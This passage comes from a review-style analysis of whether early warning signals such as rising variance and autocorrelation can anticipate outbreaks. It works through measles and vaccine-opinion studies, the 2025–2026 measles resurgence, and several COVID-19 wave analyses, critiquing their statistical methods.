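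The theory has a better chance of working where vaccination declines slowly and the data are free of the lingering effects of a recent outbreak. In *Detecting critical slowing down in high-dimensional epidemiological systems*, Brett, Ajelli and colleagues (2020) simulated these conditions for a disease like measles, using five models that ranged from a basic SEIR model to one that simulates individual people. Vaccine uptake fell from above 90% to 70% over 15 years, and R reached 1 after 9.6 years in one model and 15.6 in another. The autocorrelation rose beforehand in all five, so slowing down does not seem to be an artefact of simple models. A year before the threshold, AUCs were between 0.75 and 0.83 for the mean and variance, and between 0.67 and 0.81 for the autocorrelation and index of dispersion.

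### Disturbances that grow before they fade

Slowing down concerns how a disturbance ends, but *Transient indicators of tipping points in infectious diseases* (O'Regan, O'Dea and colleagues, 2020) examines how one begins, using two measures. The first, reactivity, is the fastest rate at which a disturbance can grow immediately after it occurs. The second is the largest size a disturbance can reach before it fades, relative to its starting size.

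A disturbance can grow at first even in a stable system. Suppose that a missed vaccination campaign leaves an excess s of susceptible people, which produces an excess i of infections. In invented units:

ds/dt = −0.5s

di/dt = 4s − i

Both excesses eventually disappear. But if s starts at 1 and i at 0, i climbs to 2, twice the size of the original disturbance, before it declines. This matters because, as *Epidemicity conditions in spatial models of infectious diseases* explains, temporary bursts of cases can occur even when R is below the epidemic threshold of 1.

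In *Transient indicators of tipping points in infectious diseases*, O'Regan and colleagues used SIR models, which leave out the incubation period, with parameters for measles and pertussis. Disturbances typically grew faster and became larger as the tipping point approached. According to the University of Georgia's summary, the introduction of a new vaccine is one example of such a disturbance, and short-term observations could be useful in forecasting. The paper also introduces indicators that detect trends in the speed and size of this growth, and these reliably sorted case notifications by level of vaccine uptake.

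The notifications were simulated, so this work doesn't add a test on real measles data either. One possible test would compare places with different vaccine coverage after the same known disturbance, such as a suspended vaccination campaign. *Critical-like growth in non-critical transitions* (Looker, Rock and Dyson, 2026) shows that early growth can also mislead, because the same kind of amplification can increase the variance and the return time without any loss of stability.

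### Tweets and searches before the Disneyland outbreak

In December 2014, a measles outbreak began at Disneyland in California. Vaccination among the state's kindergarten children had been falling since 2010, and in some schools fewer than 70% were up to date when they enrolled. Pananos and colleagues looked for slowing down in public opinion about the vaccine during those years. In their model, x is the share of people who favour vaccination, I the share infected, ω the perceived risk of the vaccine relative to that of the disease, δ the strength of social norms, and κ the speed at which people adopt each other's views:

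dx/dt = κx(1 − x)(−ω + I + δ(2x − 1))

When there is no measles and almost everyone favours vaccination, the small share opposed, y = 1 − x, follows dy/dt ≈ −κ(δ − ω)y. A temporary rise in opposition fades at the rate κ(δ − ω), which goes to zero as the perceived risk ω approaches δ. Beyond that point, opposition grows by itself and vaccination collapses. The rate has the same form as the decay rate g(1 − R) of the case-count model, but it does not depend on R. The threshold ω = δ is a tipping point in opinion, and a population could cross the epidemic threshold R = 1 well before or after it.

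Pananos and colleagues used three sets of tweets from March 2011 to October 2016. The smallest contains 27,906 measles-related tweets with GPS coordinates in the United States. Paid online workers sorted these into pro-vaccine, anti-vaccine and other. For the two larger sets, one national and one for California, the researchers took locations from user profiles and used a trained program to sort the tweets. They counted tweets per day and removed the peak of the outbreak, from 22 January to 14 February. They detrended the counts to calculate variance and autocorrelation, and measured trends with Kendall's tau. The table shows the trends before the outbreak.

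| Indicator | US tweets with GPS | US tweets by profile | California tweets by profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-vaccine: variance | Rose | Rose | Rose |
| Pro-vaccine: lag-1 autocorrelation | Rose | No rise | Rose |
| Pro-vaccine: coefficient of variation | No rise | Rose | Rose |
| Anti-vaccine: variance | Rose | Rose | Rose |
| Anti-vaccine: lag-1 autocorrelation | Rose | No rise | No rise |
| Anti-vaccine: coefficient of variation | Fell | Fell | Fell |

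Eleven of the 18 indicators rose. Pananos and colleagues emphasise the pro-vaccine tweets from California, for which all three indicators rose before the outbreak and fell afterwards. With anti-vaccine tweets included, four of California's six indicators rose, the same number as in the national GPS set.

They had expected the coefficient of variation to rise among anti-vaccine tweets too, and called its fall surprising. Their model also produced a fall, on average, because the coefficient divides the standard deviation by the mean, and the mean rises as the number of opponents grows from a small base. The explanation is reasonable, but it came after the result, and it lets either a rise or a fall count as a match.

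Google searches for "measles" and "MMR" (the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine) between 2011 and 2015 showed a similar pattern. The indicators generally rose before the outbreak and fell after it, more clearly for California than for the United States as a whole and more clearly for "MMR" than for "measles". A search doesn't show whether the person favours the vaccine, so Pananos and colleagues had to assume that people search more when opinion is divided.

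### Opinion, publicity and the missing comparison states

The tweets may be a poor measure of opinion. Pro-vaccine tweets outnumbered anti-vaccine ones by five to one in the set sorted by people, but by only 1.3 to one in the national set sorted by the program. Users who share their GPS position may differ from others, but a gap this wide suggests the sets do not measure the same thing. The program was also wrong about roughly one in five of the tweets it labelled pro-vaccine or anti-vaccine.

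Publicity is a simpler explanation for the trends. A vaccine controversy produces more tweets and larger day-to-day swings in their number, and subtracting a smoothed average removes the growth in the number of tweets but not the growth in the swings. Pananos and colleagues checked whether a growing number of Twitter users could explain the rise, and argued that if it did, the indicators would not have declined after the outbreak. That argument counts against growth in users but not against publicity, which also fades after an outbreak.

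The autocorrelation is especially doubtful as a sign of slowing down. When Pananos and colleagues counted tweets by week instead of by day, the trend in autocorrelation disappeared or reversed. They suggest that online news stories typically last less than a day, too briefly to show up in weekly counts. If so, the daily autocorrelation may reflect how long people keep discussing a story rather than how long opinion takes to recover.

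Pananos and colleagues compared California only with the whole United States, which includes California and followed the same news. A fair estimate of the false alarm rate would need data from states where vaccination held steady and no outbreak followed. Google provides search data for individual states, so this seems feasible. They checked only in the model that the indicators stay flat around an outbreak when the population is far from the tipping point. Even when the model included an approach to the tipping point, only about two thirds of its runs showed the expected rise and fall in each indicator for pro-vaccine opinion.

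Pananos and colleagues think California came close to the tipping point but retreated without crossing it, because the outbreak frightened people into vaccinating. They acknowledge that the indicators can't predict whether a population will retreat or cross the tipping point. Nobody has measured ω, so the distance to the tipping point is unknown. Tredennick and colleagues raised the same objection to tests on raw data. Pananos and colleagues name three episodes in which a population apparently did cross such a threshold, including the refusal of the MMR vaccine in England and Wales in the 1990s and 2000s. These episodes would make better test cases, although they began before Twitter existed. *Spatial early warning signals of social and epidemiological tipping points* (Phillips, Anand and Bauch, 2020) later tested indicators of how opinions cluster on a social network, but in a model.

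### The resurgence of 2025 and 2026

On 17 November 2026, the Pan American Health Organization announced that the United States, Mexico and Bolivia had lost their measles elimination status, a year after sustained transmission returned to Canada. Xinhua's *U.S., Mexico, Bolivia lose measles elimination status* (2026) reports that one lineage of the virus had circulated continuously for at least 12 months in each of the three countries.

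The American resurgence began in Texas in early 2025 with two imported cases, according to CIDRAP's *US ‘highly likely’ to lose measles elimination status this fall, analysis warns* (2026), and the country had 2,288 confirmed cases that year. By mid-November 2026 it had more than 5,400 cases for the year, the highest annual figure since 1991. The slow change that the theory requires was probably present. Yeni Şafak's *US Reportedly Loses Measles-Elimination Status* (2026) gives kindergarten coverage as 95% in 2019–2020 and about 92% in 2025–2026. Two doses protect 97% of people, so the susceptible share of kindergartners rose from about 8% to 11%. *Measles Resurgence in Bangladesh, 2026* (2026) likewise attributes that country's outbreak to immunity gaps that accumulated over time.

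No one seems to have tested whether variance or autocorrelation rose before any of these outbreaks. The closest work is a framework for judging elimination status quickly from readily available data, described by the University of Nebraska Medical Center (2026). Its designers also offer it as an early warning for other countries. But elimination status depends on whether the virus has already circulated for a year, so the framework applies at a later stage than the indicators, which are meant to give warning before an outbreak.

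Such a test would be difficult. After elimination, most places report no measles in most weeks, and long runs of zeros make autocorrelation erratic, as Delecroix and colleagues found for West Nile virus. Unvaccinated people also live close together, whereas all five simulated models of declining uptake gave every newborn the same chance of vaccination. R could therefore pass 1 in one community while the state's counts stay flat until an imported case starts an outbreak, much as Kuehn and colleagues describe.

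But the resurgence allows a comparison that the Kericho record did not. Several countries in the Americas lost their elimination status within about a year and others kept it, so researchers could compare the indicators in both groups over the preceding decade, allowing for infections that spread between neighbouring countries. Tredennick and colleagues wrote that the definitive test would be to record forecasts first and then check them against later cases. The best places to try this would be countries that still have their elimination status but are losing vaccination coverage.

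## COVID-19 country by country: the first wave and the waves that followed

COVID-19 provided the large quantities of raw case counts that the measles tests lacked. From early 2020, dozens of countries published daily counts of new cases, and most went through several waves, so researchers could apply one method to many outbreaks of the same disease. But a signal before a surge in cases counts as a warning under the theory only if it appeared while R was still below 1, and for COVID-19 it is often doubtful that it did.

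### Seven of nine countries in the first wave

Kaur, Sarkar and colleagues (2020), in *Anticipating the Novel Coronavirus Disease (COVID-19) Pandemic*, studied the first wave in India, China, South Korea, the United States, Singapore, Germany, Italy, the United Kingdom and Spain. They used cumulative counts of confirmed cases. For most countries, they took a change in the gradient of the cumulative curve as the start of the outbreak and analysed only the data before it. They detrended the data, then computed the variance and lag-1 autocorrelation in a rolling window.

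Variance rose in all nine countries, though only weakly in Singapore. Autocorrelation rose in all except India and Italy, which is why later papers report that signals preceded the first wave in seven of the nine.

For those seven countries, Kaur and colleagues also estimated how often such a strong rise would occur by chance. Like Harris and colleagues in the Kericho test, they compared the real trend with trends in shuffled data, using 1,000 artificial series per country.

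| Country | Chance probability, variance | Chance probability, autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|
| China | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| South Korea | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| United States | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| Singapore | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Germany | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| United Kingdom | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| Spain | 0.001 | 0.21 |

At the 0.05 level, the rise in variance is statistically significant in four countries and the rise in autocorrelation is significant in South Korea, while the United Kingdom is borderline. Neither rise is significant in Germany or Singapore. The "seven of nine" figure therefore includes rises that could easily have been due to chance.

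The analysis also allowed choices that could favour finding a warning signal. Kaur and colleagues chose the window size separately for each country after seeing how it affected the results, and wide bandwidths reversed the trend in variance for South Korea and Singapore. India showed only weak signals in the first 40 days. When they extended its series to the national lockdown on 25 March, 55 days after the first case, all the indicators rose, but the added days also contained more of the outbreak. As *The potential of resilience indicators to anticipate infectious disease outbreaks* points out, Kaur and colleagues reported neither a lead time nor a false alarm rate.

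### Why cumulative counts mislead

Critical slowing down concerns how quickly a system returns to its resting state after a disturbance, but a cumulative case count has no resting state, whatever the value of R. If a wedding adds five infections to a disease below the epidemic threshold, the number of new cases per day eventually returns to normal, but the cumulative count stays permanently higher.

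Variance and autocorrelation can rise in cumulative counts even when transmission is steady. Suppose daily counts vary independently around 10, with a variance of 10. Across many repeats of the same epidemic, the variance of the cumulative count would rise from 100 after 10 days to 400 after 40, and the correlation between totals on neighbouring days would rise from 0.95 to 0.99.

Detrending removes the steady rise, but Tuesday's total still includes any unusually high count from Monday, so neighbouring values remain similar. The shuffled series lack this similarity, so the probabilities in the table are probably too low, as they were for malaria in Kericho.

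Epidemiologists had warned against cumulative counts before the pandemic. King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015), in *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*, simulated outbreaks with a known transmission rate, then fitted a model to the weekly cases and to the cumulative counts. With cumulative counts, their 99% confidence intervals contained the true reproduction number in only about 25% of simulations. The estimates look far more precise than they are because the errors in neighbouring totals are not independent and adding up the cases smooths away much of the noise. *Temporal Variations in the Effective Reproduction Number*, a study of the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa, raises the same objection about independence.

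King and colleagues advise against ever fitting models to cumulative data. The advice applies even more strongly to calculating variance and autocorrelation, because these indicators are meant to measure the noise that accumulation smooths away.

### A virus that arrived above the threshold

Even daily counts would not have made the first wave a valid test of the indicators. The theory describes a disease that persists through imported cases while R slowly rises towards 1. COVID-19 was new, and its R was already well above 1 when the first infected travellers arrived, so no country had a gradual rise towards the threshold for the indicators to detect.

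Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that R was above 1 from the beginning, but suggest that the first major outbreak may have been delayed, occurring only at a value of R higher than 1. They interpret a quiet initial phase of about 20 to 50 days as a stable state before a sudden transition.

Ordinary exponential growth can look the same. If infections start at one and double every three days, there are about 1,000 after 30 days and 100,000 after 50. On a graph that reaches 100,000, the first month looks flat and the curve then seems to shoot up. The growth rate is constant throughout, so the change in gradient doesn't mark a threshold.

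*The potential of resilience indicators to anticipate infectious disease outbreaks* reaches a similar conclusion about new pathogens that jump from wild animals to people, for which no suitable earlier data exist. The review covers three tests on the first wave of COVID-19, which gave conflicting results. One used Fisher information, which the review describes as a measure of a system's disorder, and found no slowing down. Another, by O'Brien and Clements, missed most first waves.

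### An alarm that restarts after each wave

O'Brien and Clements (2021), in *Early warning signal reliability varies with COVID-19 waves*, analysed daily new cases in 24 countries (their results refer to 24 besides the United Kingdom) from 30 January 2020 to 9 June 2021. They used the reported counts without detrending. They fitted a smooth curve to the cases, adding one day at a time, and dated the start of a wave to when its slope became significantly greater than zero.

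They used three indicators, the standard deviation (as a measure of variance), the lag-1 autocorrelation and the skewness. Instead of a rolling window, they used an expanding window, which includes all the data since the start of the series. The alarm works as follows:

1. Each day, the method compares an indicator with its own past. It subtracts the average of the indicator's values so far and divides the result by their standard deviation.
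2. It adds the three results to form a composite score.
3. A signal occurs when the composite exceeds its own average so far by more than two standard deviations.
4. A signal on two consecutive days counts as a warning.

O'Brien and Clements used the first seven days of each series only to train the method. A large wave raises the averages so much that it can hide the next wave, so they ended the series once a wave had subsided and began a new one.

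The rule detects sudden changes better than gradual ones. If an indicator climbs in a straight line from the start of the series, then after the first few weeks its latest value is always about 1.7 standard deviations above its average so far, and it never reaches two. An indicator that has been flat and then starts doubling every few days soon passes two. But the theory predicts a gradual rise as R approaches 1, while rapid doubling is typical of an epidemic that has already started.

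Requiring a signal on two consecutive days may also be a weak safeguard against chance. An expanding window contains almost the same data on neighbouring days, so a chance fluctuation that produces a signal on one day may well produce one on the next. Measuring how often this happens requires data from periods that were not followed by a wave, and O'Brien and Clements did not report a false alarm rate.

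### More misses in the first wave, late alarms in the third

The table shows the share of waves that the indicators missed, averaged over all indicators, and the average timing of the composite alarm.

| Wave | Share missed | Composite alarm, relative to the start of the wave |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.62 | 14.6 days before |
| Second | 0.27 | 13.2 days before |
| Third | 0.22 | 5.0 days after |

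The composite missed about 28% of all waves, fewer than any of its parts. The variance missed 37%, the skewness 43% and the autocorrelation 53%, although autocorrelation is the indicator most closely tied to critical slowing down.

In the United Kingdom, the three waves started on 9 March 2020, 15 September 2020 and 18 May 2021. The alarm missed the first, preceded the second by 48 days and came ten days after the third began. *The potential of resilience indicators to anticipate infectious disease outbreaks* reports that the method anticipated two of the three waves, with a lead time of 0 to 48 days, but the rule of two consecutive days gave advance warning of only the second.

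The miss rate was lower for the third wave (0.22) than for the second (0.27), although O'Brien and Clements describe the second wave as having the lowest. They consider this consistent with the theory, because lockdowns had pushed R below 1 after the first wave, so only the second wave crossed the threshold from below. O'Brien also told the University of Bristol that the signals were most reliable before the second wave.

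The 0.05 difference in miss rate means little, because only nine of the 24 countries had a third wave and the gap amounts to less than one country. More importantly, an alarm after the start of a wave still counted as a detection. This is partly why the third wave was seldom missed, so the miss rate can't show which wave the method predicted best. Lead times were better for the second wave than for the third, but no better than for the first.

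The lead time for the first wave is the hardest result to reconcile with the theory. The composite signalled that wave an average of 14.6 days ahead, although by O'Brien and Clements's reasoning it involved no critical slowing down. For the second wave, where they expected slowing down, the average lead was about a day shorter. If early growth can produce a two-week lead in the first wave, a similar lead in the second is not evidence of slowing down.

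The average lead times also appear to leave out the waves that had no alarm. In European countries, the composite's alarm came an average of 26 days before the first wave, but it missed 78% of the waves. That rate would fit seven misses in nine countries, in which case the 26-day average comes from only two countries. In Asia, the alarm came an average of 19 days ahead and missed only 20% of the waves.

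O'Brien and Clements acknowledge other limits. The signals appeared only briefly, which makes them hard for policymakers to use. In some countries, including Argentina, Colombia and India, the quiet interval before the third wave lasted only one or two weeks. They also warn that testing changed over time. In the simulations of O'Dea and Drake described earlier, better reporting alone raised the variance and autocorrelation of case counts, and raw daily counts from 2020 are not corrected for changes in reporting.

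For the second wave in Europe, O'Brien and Clements report an average lead of 27 days and a miss rate of 33%, whereas *Overlapping timescales obscure early warning signals of the second COVID-19 wave* found that the indicators generally fell before the wave.

### Ten places sorted by how fast R rose

In *Performance of early warning signals for disease re-emergence*, Proverbio, Kemp and colleagues (2022) asked whether the indicators work when the theory's conditions hold. They studied the return of COVID-19 between March and mid-September 2020 in ten places: Austria, Denmark, Israel, Japan, Luxembourg, Nepal, Singapore, South Korea, the Australian state of Victoria and the Italian region of Veneto.

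They selected places with good data by excluding countries with very few active cases, countries where more than 5% of tests were positive near the threshold (a sign of too little testing) and countries where the epidemic was very uneven, such as Italy as a whole. This reduces errors, but it also removes places with few cases, where an early warning would be most valuable.

Where possible, they used the number of people currently infected instead of new cases, which brings the data closer to the theory. Luxembourg published this number. For the other places, they estimated it by subtracting deaths and recoveries from the cumulative case count, so the results there depend on how accurately the authorities recorded recoveries.

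Unlike Kaur and colleagues or O'Brien and Clements, they estimated R for each day. They fitted a straight line to R from its lowest point after the first wave to the date of re-emergence. They counted the rise as slow if it took much longer than the serial interval of COVID-19, about four days. They also checked whether the fluctuations in the data followed a bell curve, as the theory assumes.

Victoria, Austria, Luxembourg, Singapore and Veneto had a slow rise, while Denmark, Israel and Nepal had a fast one. South Korea and Japan were in between. Proverbio and colleagues put South Korea in the slow group and Japan in the fast one because South Korea's fluctuations were closer to a bell curve. They set no fixed cut-off for speed, so these assignments involved judgement. With six places in the slow group and four in the fast one, moving one could change the results noticeably.

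They then detrended the data with a smoothed average and with an ARIMA time-series model tuned to each place. They computed four indicators in a 14-day window and measured each trend with Kendall's tau. The AUC shows how well tau distinguished the days around the re-emergence (30 days before to five days after) from earlier days in the same place.

| Indicator | Slow rise, smoothed average | Slow rise, ARIMA | Fast rise, smoothed average | Fast rise, ARIMA |
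|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Lag-1 autocorrelation | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Skewness | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.46 |

In the slow group, only the variance performed clearly better than guessing. The autocorrelation scored close to 0.5, about the same as guessing, perhaps partly because 14 daily values are too few to estimate it well. In the fast group, the variance tended to fall before the disease returned. Israel's variance was flat or slightly falling around the threshold date and did not rise until more than 20 days later.

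Proverbio and colleagues attribute the fall that produced the AUC of 0.09 to indicators that had not yet settled after the first wave, or to delays. They reject treating a fall as the signal, which could in principle make such a low AUC useful. A fall left over from an earlier wave would occur whether or not another wave was coming.

The contrast between the groups supports the condition that R must rise slowly, but a health officer could not have used the check in time, because the straight line runs to the date of re-emergence, which is known only afterwards. An officer with a reliable daily estimate of R could also watch R itself approach 1, and would have less need for an indirect indicator.

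All ten places in the study also had a second wave, so the quiet days used for comparison come from earlier in the same records, often while the first wave was still receding. The AUC of 0.71 therefore partly measures how well variance distinguishes a declining epidemic from one that has stopped declining. The mean number of infections might distinguish them just as well, but Proverbio and colleagues did not include it among their indicators.

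The study's best lead time was five days, in Luxembourg, where conditions were almost ideal. The country tested more than 70,000 people a week in a population of about 600,000, and its variance rose before the threshold date with every window size the researchers tried. They could not reliably estimate lead times for the other places, and they describe the method as currently capable of on-time detection rather than prediction.

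Lead times were also short with genomic data. *Phylogenomic early warning signals for SARS-CoV-2 epidemic waves* tested indicators derived from family trees of the virus on seven waves in the United Kingdom, using 1.38 million combinations of indicators and settings. About 3% of the combinations gave a correct signal for every wave. One of the best, chosen for long lead times and few false alarms, gave its signal 5.4 days before a wave on average, ranging from 20 days before the wave began to seven days after. Because it was picked in hindsight from so many combinations, it would probably do worse in practice.

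### When early growth looks like a warning

All three studies dated the start of the outbreak by a marker that can fall after R passed 1.

| Study | What marks the start of the outbreak |
|---|---|
| Kaur and colleagues | In most countries, a change in the gradient of cumulative cases |
| O'Brien and Clements | A significant upward slope in daily cases |
| Proverbio and colleagues | The first day on which the estimated probability that R exceeds 1 reaches its maximum of 1 |

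The third definition gives the date closest to the epidemic threshold, but that date is still late. When R is exactly 1, the estimated probability that it exceeds 1 should be about a half, so by the time that probability reaches 1, R has probably been above the threshold for some days. Proverbio and colleagues acknowledge that the date is conservative. Even the five-day lead in Luxembourg may have been shorter when measured from the threshold itself.

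Infections may not double until weeks after R passes 1. Suppose that R rises by 0.01 a day, the infectious period is five days and there are no imported cases. The number of infected people is lowest on the day R passes 1. After s days it has grown by a factor of exp(0.001s²), which is 1.18 after 13 days and about 2 after 26. An analyst who dates the wave from the doubling of infections would credit an alarm on day 13 with a 13-day lead, about the same as the composite's average for the second wave, even though the epidemic had by then been sustaining itself for 13 days.

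Growth can trigger such an alarm without any slowing down. Suppose daily cases double every four days in a perfectly smooth curve and the analyst subtracts the average of the past seven days. The average lags behind, so about 37% of each day's count remains, which is 37 cases when the count is 100 and 370 when it is 1,000. These residuals look like growing fluctuations, although the series contains no randomness. The method of O'Brien and Clements does not detrend, so growth affects the variance directly.

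O'Brien and Clements regard the sensitivity to growth as an advantage because it lets the method detect any rapid increase, whether or not R crosses 1 from below. They support this with simulations from Jäger and Füllsack's 2019 article *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, in which the indicators rise during early exponential growth. Such a signal correctly shows that cases are growing, but it is a false alarm if the user takes it to mean that a stable state is losing its stability.

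The choice of indicator could help to show whether R is still below 1 or already above it. According to *Overlapping timescales obscure early warning signals of the second COVID-19 wave*, the mean and variance keep rising after R passes 1, while some other indicators should peak there. A rising variance therefore does not show which side of the threshold a country is on. In the COVID-19 tests, variance passed the chance test in more countries than autocorrelation did, missed fewer waves and had a higher AUC when R rose slowly. We would expect this if the signals came mostly from epidemic growth, though autocorrelation is also harder to estimate from short series.

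Before the threshold, a government could keep R below 1 with modest measures. An alarm after the threshold comes too late for that, but it could still save many lives. O'Brien and Clements cite estimates that strong measures two weeks earlier might have halved deaths in the pandemic. But simpler methods can also detect growth after the threshold, such as the growth-rate rule that Kuehn and colleagues applied to measles or a plot of daily cases on a logarithmic scale. None of the three studies compared its indicators with such a method, so it is unknown whether the variance revealed the growth any sooner.

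## The second COVID-19 wave in Europe: why the indicators fell

The second wave should have suited the theory better than the first, because R had to cross the epidemic threshold from below. O'Brien and Clements reported alarms for most second waves, but Dablander, Heesterbeek and colleagues found that the indicators in Europe mostly fell (*Overlapping Time Scales Obscure Early Warning Signals of the Second COVID-19 Wave*, preprint 2021, journal article 2022). They attributed the fall to the first wave, which was still fading when R began to rise again.

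### Ten indicators in 27 countries

Dablander and colleagues used the World Health Organization's daily case counts from March to October 2020. The data covered the United Kingdom and every country in the European Union except Spain, where a strong weekend effect in reporting caused problems for their model of R. The model estimates R and the daily number of new infections together, allowing for the time between one infection and the next and for the delay before a case is reported.

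Each country's series runs from the day R was lowest after the first wave to the day it peaked after passing 1. The series range from 14 days in Denmark to 110 in France, with a median of about six weeks. Dablander and colleagues subtracted the average of the last four days from the counts and computed the ten indicators of the Kericho test in a 15-day window. Both steps use only past data, but choosing the start and end dates required hindsight.

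Dablander and colleagues used a stricter null model than the shuffling in Kericho, because it kept the resemblance between neighbouring days that shuffling destroys. For each country they fitted a time-series model in which each day's count depends on recent counts and recent random shocks, then generated 500 artificial series from it. They compared Kendall's tau in the real and artificial series at the 0.05 level. They did not state whether they split that level between rises and falls, so the table gives the number of results expected by chance under both readings.

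| | Observed | Expected if the 0.05 is split | Expected if each direction gets 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant rises, out of 270 tests | 22 | 7 | 14 |
| Significant falls, out of 270 tests | 61 | 7 | 14 |
| Countries with at least one rise, out of 27 | 16 | 6 | 11 |

Theory predicts a rise in every indicator except the coefficient of variation. Rises were somewhat more common than expected by chance, but falls were almost three times as common as rises. Latvia and the United Kingdom had the most rises, with three each. Eleven countries, including France, Austria, Sweden and Poland, had none. The last row of the table assumes that the ten indicators are independent. Because they overlap, chance rises would probably cluster in fewer countries than that row shows.

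Several countries had a significant rise in skewness or in the first difference of the variance, but the mean, variance, index of dispersion and autocorrelation tended to fall. Dablander and colleagues consider variance and autocorrelation the most important of the ten indicators, because critical slowing down necessarily affects both.

The choice of dates favoured the indicators, since each series continues after R has passed 1 and includes some of the new growth. In France, R rose from 0.77 to 1.27, so if it climbed steadily, more than half of the series came after R passed 1. The pattern of falls also persisted when Dablander and colleagues varied the detrending window from 2 to 20 days and the indicator window from 5 to 30. A few individual results mean little, such as Denmark's lack of a significant rise or fall, because its 14-day series was shorter than the 15-day window.

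*The potential of resilience indicators to anticipate infectious disease outbreaks* misreports this result. It states that signs of slowing down appeared in 16 of the 27 countries, "with some countries raising an alarm for only one of the 10 waves studied". The original study covered only the second wave, and ten is the number of indicators. Twelve countries had a significant rise in exactly one indicator. The figure of 16 countries is correct, but it includes any country where at least one indicator rose, even if the other nine stayed flat or fell.

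### How the first wave hides the approach to the second

After R falls below 1, cases decline gradually towards a resting level that depends on imports. Many people are still infected, and each of them infects a little less than one other person on average. Starting the series at the lowest R does not avoid this decline, because that is when infections shrink fastest in percentage terms.

Fluctuations shrink as cases fall. Random variation is smaller when there are fewer cases. Detrending also leaves part of a decline in the data, as it does with growth, and this part shrinks with the count. If cases halve every 14 days in a perfectly smooth curve, the average of the last four days is about 8% above the latest count. The difference is 79 cases when the count is 1,000 and 8 when it is 100, so the variance falls a hundredfold without any change in how quickly the disease recovers from disturbances.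 The autocorrelation probably falls for a similar reason. In a steep decline, neighbouring days resemble each other because they all lie below their trailing averages, and this resemblance fades as the curve flattens.

If R starts to rise before cases have settled, cases continue to fall, but more slowly. This lasts as long as R stays below 1 and cases are well above the resting level. The indicators therefore fall just when a warning would be useful. Slowing down may be present, but it affects the fluctuations much less than the end of the first wave does.

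### A simulated second wave after 200 days and after 50

Dablander and colleagues tested this explanation with an SEIR model of a population of one million, of whom 10,000 were infected at the start. They cancelled the effect of growing immunity on R so that they could control R directly, and lowered it from 3 to 0.5 within 25 days. The incubation period averaged 5.2 days and the infectious period 10 days, and imported cases arrived from day 50.

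In the first scenario, R stayed at 0.5 for 200 days and then rose steadily to 1 over another 200. Variance and autocorrelation both rose before the second wave. Neither rose in comparison runs where R stayed low and no second wave followed. The indicators behave as the theory predicts when cases have time to settle.

In the second scenario, R stayed at 0.5 for only 50 days. This time, variance and autocorrelation fell at first whether or not a second wave followed. Variance rose slightly just before the second wave, but autocorrelation did not.

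With the model's parameters, 50 days is too short. At R = 0.5 the decay time is about 26 days, and imports alone sustain about 40 new infections a day. Suppose daily infections are 1,000 above this resting level when R reaches 0.5.

| Days at R = 0.5 | Daily infections still above the resting level |
|---|---|
| 25 | 390 |
| 50 | 150 |
| 100 | 23 |
| 200 | Less than 1 |

After 50 days the remnant of the first wave is still almost four times the resting level. After 200 days it has practically disappeared.

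Dablander and colleagues then varied both the time at R = 0.5 and the time R took to climb back to 1, from 25 to 200 days. They simulated 500 epidemics for each combination and stopped each series when R reached 1. To calculate the AUC, they compared these epidemics with others in which R stayed at 0.5.

| Time at R = 0.5 | Results |
|---|---|
| 200 days | All indicators except kurtosis and the coefficient of variation did well, and the mean and variance did best |
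| 100 days | The mean and variance still did well, but most others did worse |
| 50 days | The variance did worse. If R returned to 1 in under 75 days, the AUC of the autocorrelation, autocovariance, decay time and index of dispersion fell below 0.5 |
| 25 days | The same pattern, but stronger |

Most indicators performed better when R took longer to return to 1. The variance had an AUC of about 0.99 for the slowest changes and 0.6 for the fastest, according to the systematic review. Dablander and colleagues consider a return to 1 in less than 50 days the most realistic scenario for Europe in 2020, because R hardly ever stayed at a constant low level there.

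### A high AUC without an alarm

Even under these unfavourable conditions, the mean had an excellent AUC. It fell in both groups of simulations, but less before a second wave, so its high AUC is consistent with the fall in the mean in the European data. The coefficient of variation and the index of dispersion also separated the two groups very well, because they fell more before a second wave.

For example, suppose Kendall's tau for the mean is always about −0.6 before a second wave and −0.9 otherwise. The AUC is then 1, because every epidemic heading for a second wave ranks above every other epidemic. But a test for a rising mean never raises an alarm, because tau is negative in both groups. In the simulations, the test Dablander and colleagues had applied to the real data detected almost no second waves.

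The null model wrongly assumes that case counts fluctuate around a constant level, so its values of tau centre on zero, whereas tau in a fading epidemic is negative from the start. So the 61 falls in Europe show mainly that cases were still declining. They can't serve as a warning, because the indicators also fall when no second wave follows.

A better null model would simulate a fading first wave in which R stays low. The test would then be whether the real indicators fall less than the simulated ones. This requires a model of the epidemic, which the indicators were supposed to make unnecessary. It would also favour the mean as an indicator, because a health agency would in effect be checking whether cases were falling more slowly than expected, and it can do that without measuring fluctuations.

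### Limits of the explanation

The simulations show that an unfinished first wave can make the indicators fall, but not that this happened in each of the 27 countries. Dablander and colleagues attribute the poor performance to both the fading first wave and the rapid rise of R. Their table of countries allows a rough check of the second cause. If the rapid rise had been the main problem, more indicators should have risen in the countries where R rose most slowly. In the eight slower countries, those with series of 59 days or longer, an average of 0.6 indicators rose and 3 fell, compared with 0.9 and 1.9 in the other 19. This suggests that the fading first wave mattered more, although a fall is also easier to detect in a longer series. A more direct test would be to rank the countries by how close cases were to a stable level when R turned upwards.

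The time spans in the simulations also don't apply to real countries. The average time between one infection and the next is about 15 days in the model (the sum of the incubation and infectious periods), but the serial interval of COVID-19 is about four days, according to Proverbio and colleagues. Real epidemics therefore settle faster than simulated ones at the same R. With a four-day interval, the decay time at R = 0.5 would be about 6 days instead of 26, and 50 days would be ample. Dablander and colleagues write that they did not aim to reproduce the real outbreak accurately.

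The explanation still holds after this correction because R did not fall as far in Europe as in the simulations. The median country's lowest R was 0.77. At that value and with a four-day interval, the decay time is about 15 days, so 95% of the excess cases take about 46 days to disappear. The median country took about six weeks to go from its lowest R to its next peak, and cases fell more slowly as R rose. Most countries therefore probably had too little time to settle, but by a smaller margin than the simulations suggest.

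Changes in testing could have distorted both the case counts and the estimates of R. Dablander and colleagues did not correct the reported numbers for such changes, although their method limits how long a change in testing affects the estimated R. If testing expanded over the summer, better reporting would have raised the variance and autocorrelation, so it is unlikely to explain why they fell.

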